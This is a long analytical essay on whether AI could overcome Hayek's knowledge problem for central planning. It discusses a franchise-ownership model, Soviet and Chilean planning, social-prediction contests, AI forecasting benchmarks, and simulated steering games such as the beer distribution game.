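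The model divides the money using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it would add by joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. The managers can work together only if headquarters is also present. In half of the orders, a given manager joins before headquarters and so has to work alone. In a sixth, the manager joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining third the manager completes the group.

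Two numbers then determine the answer. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which a manager's extra effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. Local autonomy, α, is the share of that effort's value that the manager could still earn with one café and no headquarters.

Suppose an extra day spent learning local tastes is worth $60 when a manager and headquarters run one café together. With α at 0.2, the day is worth $12 to a manager working alone, and with λ at 2, it is worth $120 when headquarters controls both cafés.

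- If the managers own the cafés, the day brings its manager a sixth of $60 plus half of $12, which is $16.
- If headquarters owns both, the day brings its manager a sixth of $120, which is $20. A manager alone has no café and earns nothing.

The manager also gets a third of what the day adds for the full group, but that is the same in both cases. So the managers try harder under central ownership. Headquarters does too, because it always has more reason to when it owns the cafés. Centralising therefore produces more in total.

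In general, the managers try harder under central ownership if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. With α at 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. If the managers could earn half the value alone, it would be 2.5, so a multiplier of 2 would no longer guarantee the result. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for centralising to be worthwhile. Below the threshold, the managers try less hard under central ownership, but centralising can still be worthwhile if headquarters' effort matters much more than theirs.

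Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point to the model by assuming that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, and that headquarters cannot own that knowledge. When headquarters works with one manager, the other café stands idle, even if headquarters owns it. The multiplier no longer applies, so under central ownership the day is worth only a sixth of $60, or $10, to a manager. Under local ownership it is still worth $16. Headquarters has the same incentives either way. Local ownership is now better however large λ is, because headquarters can't get the benefit of coordination without the managers' knowledge.

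If AI can record what the managers know, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café. The second café then works without its manager, the multiplier applies again, and the comparison is again $20 against $16. Making knowledge transferable therefore reverses Hayek's result in this example, but it wouldn't always do so. With a multiplier of 1.5, the manager's figure under central ownership would be $15, and the outcome would depend on how much headquarters' effort is worth.

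A last version limits how many cafés headquarters can keep track of. With *N* similar cafés, of which headquarters can handle *K*, centralising is sure to be worthwhile if the multiplier λ exceeds (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). For a hundred cafés and α at 0.2, this threshold is about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés and about 1.2 if it can handle all hundred. AI that reads more of a firm's records at once therefore strengthens the case for centralising, even if it makes no new knowledge transferable.

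The model makes Hayek's argument precise enough to show which assumption it depends on, but it can't show how much local knowledge AI can transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several limits. Rare situations leave little data to learn from. Some decisions have to be made faster than a signal can travel, which is why a rover on Mars acts on its own, and the law may require a human judge or pilot. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking share of the economy. The model also assumes that everyone can tell what a café's output is worth. Mises asked where such values would come from if nobody owned or traded the means of production, and a model of a franchise doesn't address that question.

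### Which way the knowledge moves

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb objects that the model puts the unwritten knowledge in the wrong place. In a real franchise, the local routines are already in a manual, while the skills that are hard to write down, such as marketing and managing suppliers, are often at headquarters. If AI can transfer those skills, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would need the chain less.

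In the model, such an AI raises α. Moving α from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the threshold from 1.6 to 2.5. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI can favour decentralisation when knowledge moves outwards from headquarters, but they still expect centralisation wherever the gains from coordination are large. Goldfarb answers that coordination doesn't require common ownership. Shopify, for example, supplies small sellers with payments, logistics and analytics while they make their own business decisions. This is a fair point about ownership, but a platform that sets fees and search rankings makes many decisions for its sellers. Goldfarb's case also depends on many people having access to strong AI, which competition and regulation will affect.

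Davidson and the economist Heng-Fu Zou argue that AI does not solve the knowledge problem. Part of Davidson's argument is that AI learns from past data and cannot generalise beyond it. That claim is less credible now than when Davidson made it, and human entrepreneurs also have only the past to learn from. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) does not rely on it. Zou grants that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning by improving prediction, monitoring and logistics. But in Zou's view a simulated price isn't a market price, because nobody stands to gain or lose from it. A firm that bids $30,000 for a tonne of tin risks its own money, whereas a program that estimates the firm's bid has nothing at stake, and the firm may have reason to give it false information.

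These replies are partly compatible with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter. The chapter predicts bigger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and Zou agrees that AI may improve planning inside firms, platforms and governments. Both views could be right if AI enlarges the planned parts of an economy while markets continue to connect them. The chapter and Zou disagree about fully planned economies, and Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm.

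### A simulated planner that always won

A simulation can run the same economy under a planner and under a market, which never happens in history. Fernández Salguero's benchmark generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner sees demand with an average error of about 3%, calculates what every sector must produce, and prioritizes essential goods. In the market, firms respond to prices over ten rounds. A third system, the "meta-market", is the same market with smoother prices and larger reserves.

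A separate program then scores each result on eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, and combines the scores into a single loss, where lower is better. In the first ten economies, the planner's average loss was 0.10, against 0.27 for the meta-market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner had the lowest loss in all ten, and in five more held back for testing. It also won in a hundred further economies, and when a search program looked for shocks that would make it lose.

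Fernández Salguero nonetheless warns against taking this as evidence that planning is superior, for reasons that lie in the program itself:

- The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all. New firms could not enter them, whereas the planner set a target for every sector.
- The planner used the table of what each sector needs from the others. The firms never bought inputs from one another, so the two systems did not face the same production problem.
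- The planner received the hidden local information directly, with some noise added. This is the knowledge that Hayek said a centre could not collect.
- The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, whatever it did.
- The planner had a rule to supply at least 94% of essential demand where capacity allowed, and unmet essential demand was one of the main things the judge counted. The market had no such rule.

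Running more economies cannot remove these advantages, because every economy contains them. A market in which two fifths of the sectors have no producer would do badly against almost any alternative. The held-out test was also mild, since four of its five economies were of types the program had already used. The benchmark does support the narrower point that computation is not the obstacle for a planner. It does not test the objections about collection and discovery, because the planner started with most of the data and nobody in the simulation could invent anything.

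### Planned countries

The Soviet Union planned its economy by command for about six decades. Yuri Maltsev, an economist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences until 1989, wrote in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises that the state set 22 million prices, 460,000 wage rates and over 90 million work quotas. By the state's own statistics, 234 of the 277 basic consumer goods it tracked were missing from state shops. Maltsev also recalled a joke by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a fully detailed, consistent plan for one year.

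Maltsev was a fierce opponent of socialism and wrote for an institute named after Mises, but shortages on this scale are not in serious dispute. It's harder to say which objection they confirm. Maltsev reports that planners set a factory's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a factory that spent more earned more. Better computers or data would not have fixed that incentive. The Soviet record is also weak evidence about Lange's scheme, because planners allocated goods by order instead of adjusting prices to eliminate shortages.

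An authority that can understand and steer a system may still choose terrible outcomes, as in the worst Soviet disaster, the famine in Ukraine in the early 1930s. The economist Daron Acemoglu points out in a 2023 Project Syndicate column that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine and used it to take as much grain as possible while five million people starved.

Soviet planning did succeed at some things. It built up heavy industry quickly and put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. A government can meet a few chosen targets by giving them priority for steel and engineers and accepting shortages elsewhere. It cannot satisfy millions of different wants this way, because there would be no lower-priority uses left from which to take resources when plans go wrong. Mises had claimed only that a socialist economy could not allocate its resources rationally, which is consistent with the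 Soviet Union launching satellites while it was short of basic goods such as soap.

Chile tried a different approach under President Salvador Allende, in a project called Cybersyn. The British management theorist Stafford Beer, who built on Ashby's law of requisite variety, designed it as a feedback system for nationalised industry. Factories sent in production figures at short intervals, and statistical software looked for unusual changes. The system was meant to pass problems upwards only when they needed attention from above. Davidson describes Cybersyn as an attempt to carry out Lange's computer solution. Fernández Salguero describes it as a feedback architecture that left decisions to people, which seems more accurate because its designers did not try to calculate one best plan for the country. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project after about two years, too soon to show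 whether it could have managed an economy in ordinary times.

### Planned companies

Very large companies seem to show that central planning works. In the 1980s, the American biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that prescribed when each shop should mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, "not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and staff at the centre decided what each shop would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat both as early signs of what AI will do more widely, and note that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

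These examples count against the collection objection. A shop's sales on a wet Tuesday are the sort of local fact that Hayek thought would never reach the centre in time, but at Walmart they reach it at once. The retail figures are weaker evidence, because a large chain may still leave many decisions to its local managers, and chains can grow for many reasons besides better information.

But Walmart buys lorries and coffee at prices that thousands of other buyers and sellers have helped to set, so it does not have to work out for itself what they are worth. Davidson borrows the economist Murray Rothbard's argument that relying on outside prices limits how far a firm can grow. A company that makes its own engines can check whether it does so efficiently as long as somebody else sells engines. If it bought up every engine maker, it would have no outside price to compare against, and a single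 firm that owned everything would be in the position of Mises's planner. A badly planned company also loses customers to its rivals, which corrects the mistake for the wider economy even if the company never improves its planning.

General Motors had trouble planning even though it operated in a market economy. In the early 1920s it introduced elaborate central controls over capital and stock. According to the historian Richard Langlois, a downturn in 1924 revealed that the company had no reliable data on how many of its cars customers were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, hurriedly set up reports from dealers and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new registrations. The episode supports both sides of the debate over central planning, because headquarters had been planning without reliable sales data but could collect it fairly easily once it asked.

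Other knowledge inside firms is harder to collect because nobody realises that it matters. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it. The developer sees this as a technical compromise. A manager who knows who the users are might see a threat to their privacy, but has never heard of the setting. When tin is scarce, a rising price alerts people who know nothing about the mine, but the company has no similar signal to alert the manager. An AI that read all the code and customer records might make the connection, but only if somebody had thought to have it look for threats to privacy.

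### Simplifying in order to see

Planners have also tried to make the world easier to plan. The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments remake what they govern to make it "legible", so that officials can understand it from a distance. States gave people permanent surnames so that tax collectors could find them, and replaced complicated local customs of land use with plots that had one owner each.

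Scott's best-known example is German forestry. Eighteenth-century officials wanted to know how much timber a forest would yield, which is hard to measure in a mixed wood, so foresters cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species in straight rows. The first generation of trees grew well and the accounts were excellent, but the second grew much worse because the foresters had removed the plants, insects and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. The error took most of a century to show up, so nobody could have corrected it in time by watching results.

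Scott adds to Hayek's argument that planners make poor decisions because they lack local knowledge. In Scott's account, officials destroy some of the things that local people knew about, which makes the officials' simplified picture more accurate. A plan can therefore fit the official figures better each year while the forest or the village gets worse.

AI could reduce the need to simplify, since a system that can process photographs of every tree doesn't need the trees planted in straight rows. It could also make it easier to govern by whatever the system records. A reader commenting on a Cosmos Institute essay about Hayek argues that a state with sensors, machine vision and language models could attempt far more planning than today's governments do, and cause serious harm long before it reached the limits that Mises and Hayek described. The commenter therefore thinks the impossibility of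 planning everything is the wrong thing to focus on. Scott's foresters did harm even though they were trying to plan only the trees.

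## Tests of how well social outcomes can be predicted

Governments and companies hold far more data about people than any planner had in Hayek's day. Researchers can test how well anyone can predict what people will do from such data. They usually do this through a contest in which an organiser gives many teams the same data, asks them to predict the same outcomes, and scores them on cases they have not seen. If every team does badly, one researcher or method is unlikely to be the cause.

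### Six outcomes in 4,242 families

The Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known contest of this kind in social science, ran for five months in 2017. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. By the time the children were nine, interviewers had visited their homes and questioned them, their mothers, fathers and teachers. Participating teams received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families.

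The study had also collected data at age 15, which outside researchers had not yet seen. The organisers picked six outcomes from it: the child's school grades, the child's "grit", the family's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the child's main carer had lost a job or taken job training. They released these outcomes for half the families, and 160 teams tried to predict them for the rest.

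The organisers scored each entry by its R², the fraction by which it reduced the squared error compared with predicting the average for every family. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, an R² of 0.2 makes the typical error only about 11% smaller, and an R² of 0.05 makes it less than 3% smaller.

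The best entries, which often used complex machine learning and thousands of variables, were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark that used four: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. Many entries were less accurate than the benchmark.

The teams used varied methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and only weakly on the technique. Every team tended to predict poorly for children with unusually high or low grades and for families that were evicted. A better algorithm would therefore probably not have helped much with the same data, though the contest could not show whether better data would have improved the predictions.

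### More people and more outcomes

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest held under conditions about as good as social science can offer. In it, 147 researchers used data from 2020 and earlier to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. In one part, they could learn from 987 people with known outcomes in a long-running survey that covered health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children. In the other, selected teams could learn from about 4 million people, using government registers of the whole population's families, jobs, taxes, education and housing.

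The organisers used a score called F1, which combines two rates: what share of the people predicted to have a child did have one, and what share of the people who had a child were predicted to. A perfect model scores 1.

| Best model | People to learn from | Named people who had a child | New parents the model found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 987 | 91% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Registers | about 4 million | 55% | 64% | 0.59 |

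So the teams with data on four thousand times as many people got a lower score. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common, and 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of the register sample. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, not clearly above the register model's 0.59. But when they tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors.

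The registers don't record what people want. A model that used only people's stated intentions about having children scored 0.64 on the survey, better than most of the entries. Adding a different kind of data helped more than adding people. The register model hardly improved once it had about 100,000 people to learn from, but when Sivak and colleagues fed its predictions into the survey model, the survey model's score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom they had both kinds of data.

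The Fragile Families organisers had chosen only six outcomes, and others might have been easier to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for the same American families, from honours classes to household income. They had over 15,000 variables from birth to age nine and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

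The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the teenager's height (R² of 0.62), household income (0.53), and whether the main carer was married to the child's other parent (0.63). Complex models still added little, with a median gain in R² of 0.01 over a model that used a single variable. The gain for height was about 0.3, but Cantrell and colleagues found that a model with just two variables, the child's sex and height at nine, predicted height at 15 about as well as the best of the thousands of models.

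These results have limits. Cantrell and colleagues trained on only 2,121 families, predicted six years ahead, and used methods that were common when they began. Newer models already trained on many other tables of data might do better. In the 2024 Dutch contest, a language model adapted to life histories scored 0.57, slightly below the best conventional method, but language models have improved a great deal since. A better model could find patterns that earlier ones missed, but it could not detect a wish for a child that left no trace in the records.

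### Missing information and chance

Poor predictions can result from missing information or from chance. Information is missing if a fact that existed beforehand would have improved the prediction but was not in the data. Chance is the uncertainty that would remain even if the forecaster had every such fact.

Suppose a couple trying for a baby have a 5% chance of conceiving each month. To have the baby within three years, they must conceive in the first 27 months, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁷, or about 75%. A forecaster who knows all this will do best to predict a birth for every such couple, and will be wrong for about a quarter of them, even with data on another million couples.

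Sivak and colleagues used this idea to estimate a ceiling for the Dutch contest. They simulated a population in which everyone acted on their intentions and only age, partnership and intentions mattered. Chance determined how soon a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted, and whether contraception failed. They then fitted a model using all three facts about each person. Its F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for a sample like the survey, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. The best real survey model scored 0.76, so luck in conception and pregnancy accounts for only part of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

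The ceiling is uncertain. Some of what the simulation treats as luck might be predictable from genetic or medical data, which would raise the ceiling. But the simulation also leaves out luck in meeting a partner, losing a job or falling ill, and assumes that nobody changes their mind. Sivak and colleagues think the true ceiling is probably lower than their estimate, which seems right given how much the simulation omits.

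*Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) defines predictability as the upper limit on the accuracy of any prediction. It advises working on better methods only where the best existing one falls far short of that limit. For most social outcomes, nobody has estimated the limit. Sivak and colleagues could estimate one only because doctors have measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail.

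### The same songs in eight worlds

Births involve luck in each couple's life, but social outcomes can also be unpredictable because people copy one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) isolated this effect in an experiment called Music Lab, which ran the same market several times. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked.

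The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, so they chose independently, and the researchers used their downloads to measure each song's quality. The other eight groups were separate "worlds", in which visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and random assignment gave the worlds similar audiences.

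The worlds produced different hits. In a 2007 article, *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which ranked 26th of the 48 songs for quality but finished first in one world and 40th in another. Quality had some influence, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

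Popular songs also took a larger share of downloads in the eight worlds than in the independent group. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers strengthened the social influence by listing songs in order of popularity, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. This is strong evidence that social influence caused the differences, because the researchers changed the influence and kept the songs the same.

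More data about the songs or the typical listener would not have helped a forecaster predict which world would favour "Lockdown", because those facts were the same in every world. The worlds differed because of small accidents, such as which songs the first few visitors happened to download. Someone who knew the exact order of arrivals and how each visitor would react to every possible download count could perhaps have predicted the outcome, so some of the "chance" is information that nobody could realistically collect. A forecaster who watched the counts could also have made a much better guess once one song had a large lead than at the start.

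### Totals and trends

Individual luck matters less when a forecaster only has to predict a total. About 15% of the 5.9 million Dutch residents in the births study, or nearly 900,000 people, had a child in the three years. If luck were independent from one couple to the next, it would almost never change that total by as much as half a percent. A ministry could therefore plan maternity wards without knowing who would use them. Cantrell and colleagues found a mild version of this effect in their American data. Scales that combined several answers, such as an eleven-question measure of hardship, had a median R² of 0.06, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes.

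This averaging fails when the same thing affects many people at once or when people copy one another. A recession can lead thousands of couples to postpone a child in the same year. In Music Lab, a song's total depended on thousands of choices, but earlier choices influenced later ones, so early chance differences grew instead of cancelling out.

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, tested how well experts could predict national trends in the United States. Teams predicted monthly values, up to a year ahead, for measures such as life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. The first round began in May 2020 with 86 teams. The second began six months later with 120 teams, and teams from the first round could revise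 their forecasts.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a measure would stay at its historical average or continue its past trend. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. The pandemic made the year unusual, but the simple rules were tested on the same year. Teams did better if they had studied the particular subject, included people from several disciplines, used past data, and kept their models simple.

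### AI forecasters

Forecasting contests on world events use narrower questions with definite answers, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. AI systems have improved very quickly at these. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup open to both people and programs. In August, De Neufville wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI agents had become hard for skilled forecasters to beat, after thinking a year earlier that the agents could not compete. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose system came third in the spring Cup. In September an AI won the Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and another AI came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

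Metaculus also compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots from a separate contest. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question. They had led by 1.25 points that spring and by about 20 points a year before that.

The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question where the bots gave the outcome a 50% chance, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave it 61%, and a 0.26-point lead means they gave it 50.1%. Two equally good teams would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so they rule out a gap as large as the earlier one but are consistent with a modest lead for either side. Four of the ten professionals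 still beat every bot individually. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also produced a similar result. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust statistically for the change in questions since then.

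Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the entrants see the market price. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August no entrant had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. The two that came closest were the superforecasters' median and the leading AI system. Both may be very good at forecasting, but an entrant could also do well on these questions by staying close to the price, which already reflects other people's judgement.

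None of these contests measures how close the winners are to the limit of what anyone could predict. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, points out that a forecaster's raw success rate means little because it depends on how hard the questions are, and anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise every morning. Contests therefore rank forecasters against one another. If two teams both give 50% to an event that a better forecaster would have put at 95%, their head-to-head score is zero, as it would be if both had said 95%.

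People and AI can also make the same forecasting errors. Alexander's later essay *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) notes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This one case proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more worrying, and comparing human and AI forecasts would not reveal them if both were wrong in the same way.

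The limit on predictive accuracy could be far above today's best scores for some questions and barely above them for others. Finding out requires independent evidence of how much outcomes depend on chance, such as the medical data behind the Dutch simulation or the repeated worlds of Music Lab. No comparable evidence exists for most elections and wars.

### What an actor needs to predict

Predicting what one person will do, predicting a total and predicting the effect of an intervention are different tasks, and steering depends mostly on the last. Stockholm's council had to know roughly how much a congestion charge would reduce traffic, but not which drivers would stay at home. It didn't even need an accurate forecast of the next year's traffic, as long as traffic would be lower with the charge than without it.

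An intervention can have a large effect while leaving individual outcomes almost as unpredictable as before. Suppose a city gives legal help to 1,000 families at risk of eviction, and 30 of them lose their homes, compared with 60 in a similar group of 1,000 without help. The help has halved evictions, and the difference is unlikely to be luck. But whether a family received help predicts eviction with an R² of only about 0.005, a tenth of the best Fragile Families entry's score for eviction.

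This partly explains a puzzle that Salganik and colleagues raise. Researchers had published more than 750 articles using the Fragile Families data, yet nobody could use the data to predict the families' lives well. Social scientists may understand much less than they thought, or they may understand some causes without being able to predict what happens to individuals, as the city would with its legal help. The second possibility is enough to defend a well-designed trial, but not an official's claim to know what will happen to a particular child.

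Xu and colleagues argue that if a theory can't predict the future fairly accurately, interventions based on it will probably fail. That is reasonable if the theory must predict what the intervention will change, but too strong if it must predict every person's outcome or every year's total before anyone can act. Predicting events is more useful when the right action depends on timing. A health ministry that expects an epidemic in March can order vaccines in January, even if it can't prevent the epidemic.

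Some decisions concern individuals. A child-protection agency has to choose which families to visit, so it may want a prediction for each one. But a family's risk is only part of what the agency needs to know. It may be unable to help a family at very high risk, while a visit might greatly help one at moderate risk. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check, before paying for a complex model, whether it is accurate enough for the decision and whether it beats a simple model or an expert.

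AI forecasters' success with ordinary questions does not yet show that they can predict the effects of interventions. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, about what will happen if some condition holds, from causal ones, about what that condition will cause. For example, a city may raise its congestion charge because traffic is growing. A forecaster could correctly predict that if the city raises the charge next year, traffic will be heavier than it is now, even though the charge makes traffic lighter than it would otherwise be. A council that mistook this for a causal forecast might scrap an effective policy.

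About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new test. A forecaster might be able to predict a policy's effect by combining many conditional forecasts to compare cases that are alike except for the policy. Ten yes-or-no background facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. The comparison still goes wrong if the forecaster leaves out a fact that influences both the policy and the outcome.

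Causal forecasts are also hard to score, since nobody can observe a counterfactual. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to avoid this problem. They can reload a saved game, change one decision, and play on from there many times to see what difference the change makes.

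## Experiments in which people and AI steer simulated systems

Simulated worlds let researchers test steering as well as prediction. In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner began putting volunteers in charge of simulated places. The volunteers had no council to persuade and no election to lose, so any failure came from the difficulty of controlling the system rather than from politics.

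### Rulers of Tanaland and Lohhausen

*The Logic of Failure*, a blog summary of Dörner's book of that name, describes a simulation in which players had dictatorial powers over Tanaland, a fictional developing country, and had to improve its people's wellbeing. They had six sessions over ten simulated years in which to review their policies. They introduced artificial fertiliser and expanded medical care. Both measures worked as intended, so food supplies rose and fewer people died. Everything went well for the first three sessions. Then, typically in the 88th month, famine broke out because the measures together had let the population grow beyond what the land could feed.

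Lohhausen was a simulated small German town with its own watch factory. According to a blog summary, *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), 48 people each served as its mayor for ten simulated years, and many ruined the town while others did well. In *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (1983), a lecture on thinking and acting under uncertainty, Dörner compared the most and least successful players.

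The players began with a mix of problems, including widespread youth unemployment, a swimming pool that needed new tiles, and poor transport links. The bad players worked on the most conspicuous problem until a more conspicuous one came up. The good players worked out what a vague goal such as "more liveable" meant, and kept roughly the same priorities from one session to the next. They made more decisions, and supported each main measure with others, such as finance for a building programme. As the game went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions. They stopped more often to examine how they were working.

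When a factory's output fell, some failing players threatened to execute the workers for "sabotage". The game left out politics, so no one could restrain a ruler who panicked. Other failing players got headaches, missed appointments or started debating the purpose of the experiment.

Dörner reported that intelligence and education did not explain who succeeded, and put more weight on self-confidence and the ability to think in analogies. But comparing only the best and worst players exaggerates the differences between people, and some of the bad habits may have been effects of failure, since a mayor whose factory is collapsing has to switch between more emergencies. The evidence for self-examination is stronger because researchers have tested it separately. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* describes an experiment with a firefighting simulation in which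 some players paused to answer three questions about what they understood, what they did not, and what they would do differently. They performed better than players who got no questions or did an unrelated task.

### Forgetting what is on the way

Dörner's simulated towns had so many parts that it is hard to tell which ones caused players to fail. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) used a far simpler game. One person ran an economy's entire capital-goods sector, which makes products such as machinery. Each turn, the player decided only how much capital to order, aiming to keep production capacity close to demand. Players had complete information and unlimited time, yet they produced large booms and slumps even when demand had no such cycle. One reason was that they failed to account for capital they had ordered but not yet received.

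For example, suppose a warehouse holds 60 units and its manager wants 100. Orders take two periods to arrive, and nobody buys anything in the meantime. Each period, the manager orders enough to close the whole gap, forgetting what is already in transit.

| Period | Delivery | Stock | Gap to target | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
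| 4 | 40 | 140 | none | 0 |

The stock reaches 140. A manager who remembered the first order would have ordered nothing in period 2 and ended up with 100. The error grows with the delay. If orders took four periods to arrive, the forgetful manager would end up with 220. Reacting only to the current temperature works for a thermostat because the heat arrives soon after the heating comes on.

The beer distribution game, which management students have played since the 1960s, adds other people to this problem. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week the factory brews beer, and the other three order it from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries take at least three weeks. Each case in stock costs a firm 50 cents a week, and each case it owes its customer costs a dollar. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what the public buys, which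 is four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on.

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, collected 48 games with 192 players, from undergraduates to senior executives. Bookkeeping errors left only 11 games and 44 players to analyse. The discarded games tended to be slightly worse, so the results, if anything, overstate how well people played. Even so, the average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Firms ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then ended up with far too much. The swings grew along the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect. The public never bought more than eight cases a week, but the factory's orders peaked at 32 on average.

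Sterman estimated that players took account of only 34% of the beer they had on order. The factory manager in the "Grizzly" team ignored beer in transit completely. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this manager's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory's stock peaked at 69 cases. The factory manager in the "Suds" team faced larger orders, which reached 50 cases, but counted everything in transit and raised production by less than the distributor had raised its orders. One careful player could therefore reduce the swings in orders at one stage of the chain, but could not stop the other three players from causing them.

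After the game, most players drew customer demand as rising and falling sharply, and some refused to believe that it had been nearly constant. They blamed the customers and thought better forecasts would have helped. But even a perfect forecast would not correct the mistake of forgetting goods already in transit. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (2006), Croson and Donohue told every player how likely each level of demand was, and the bullwhip effect persisted.

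Real firms keep better records than this. Sterman suggested that the problem in a real industry is that managers cannot see everyone else's orders, not that they forget their own. A developer who starts an office block because rents are high may not know how many rivals have done the same. American production figures from 1947 to 1987 show swings that grow larger from consumer goods back to raw materials, though other causes can also produce that pattern.

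### AI players

AI agents make the beer game's characteristic mistake less often than people, but they make other mistakes. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four positions to language models and compared their results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models had about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were a third lower than the students', and a small model called Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% lower, or about 80% lower with a spending limit and shared information.

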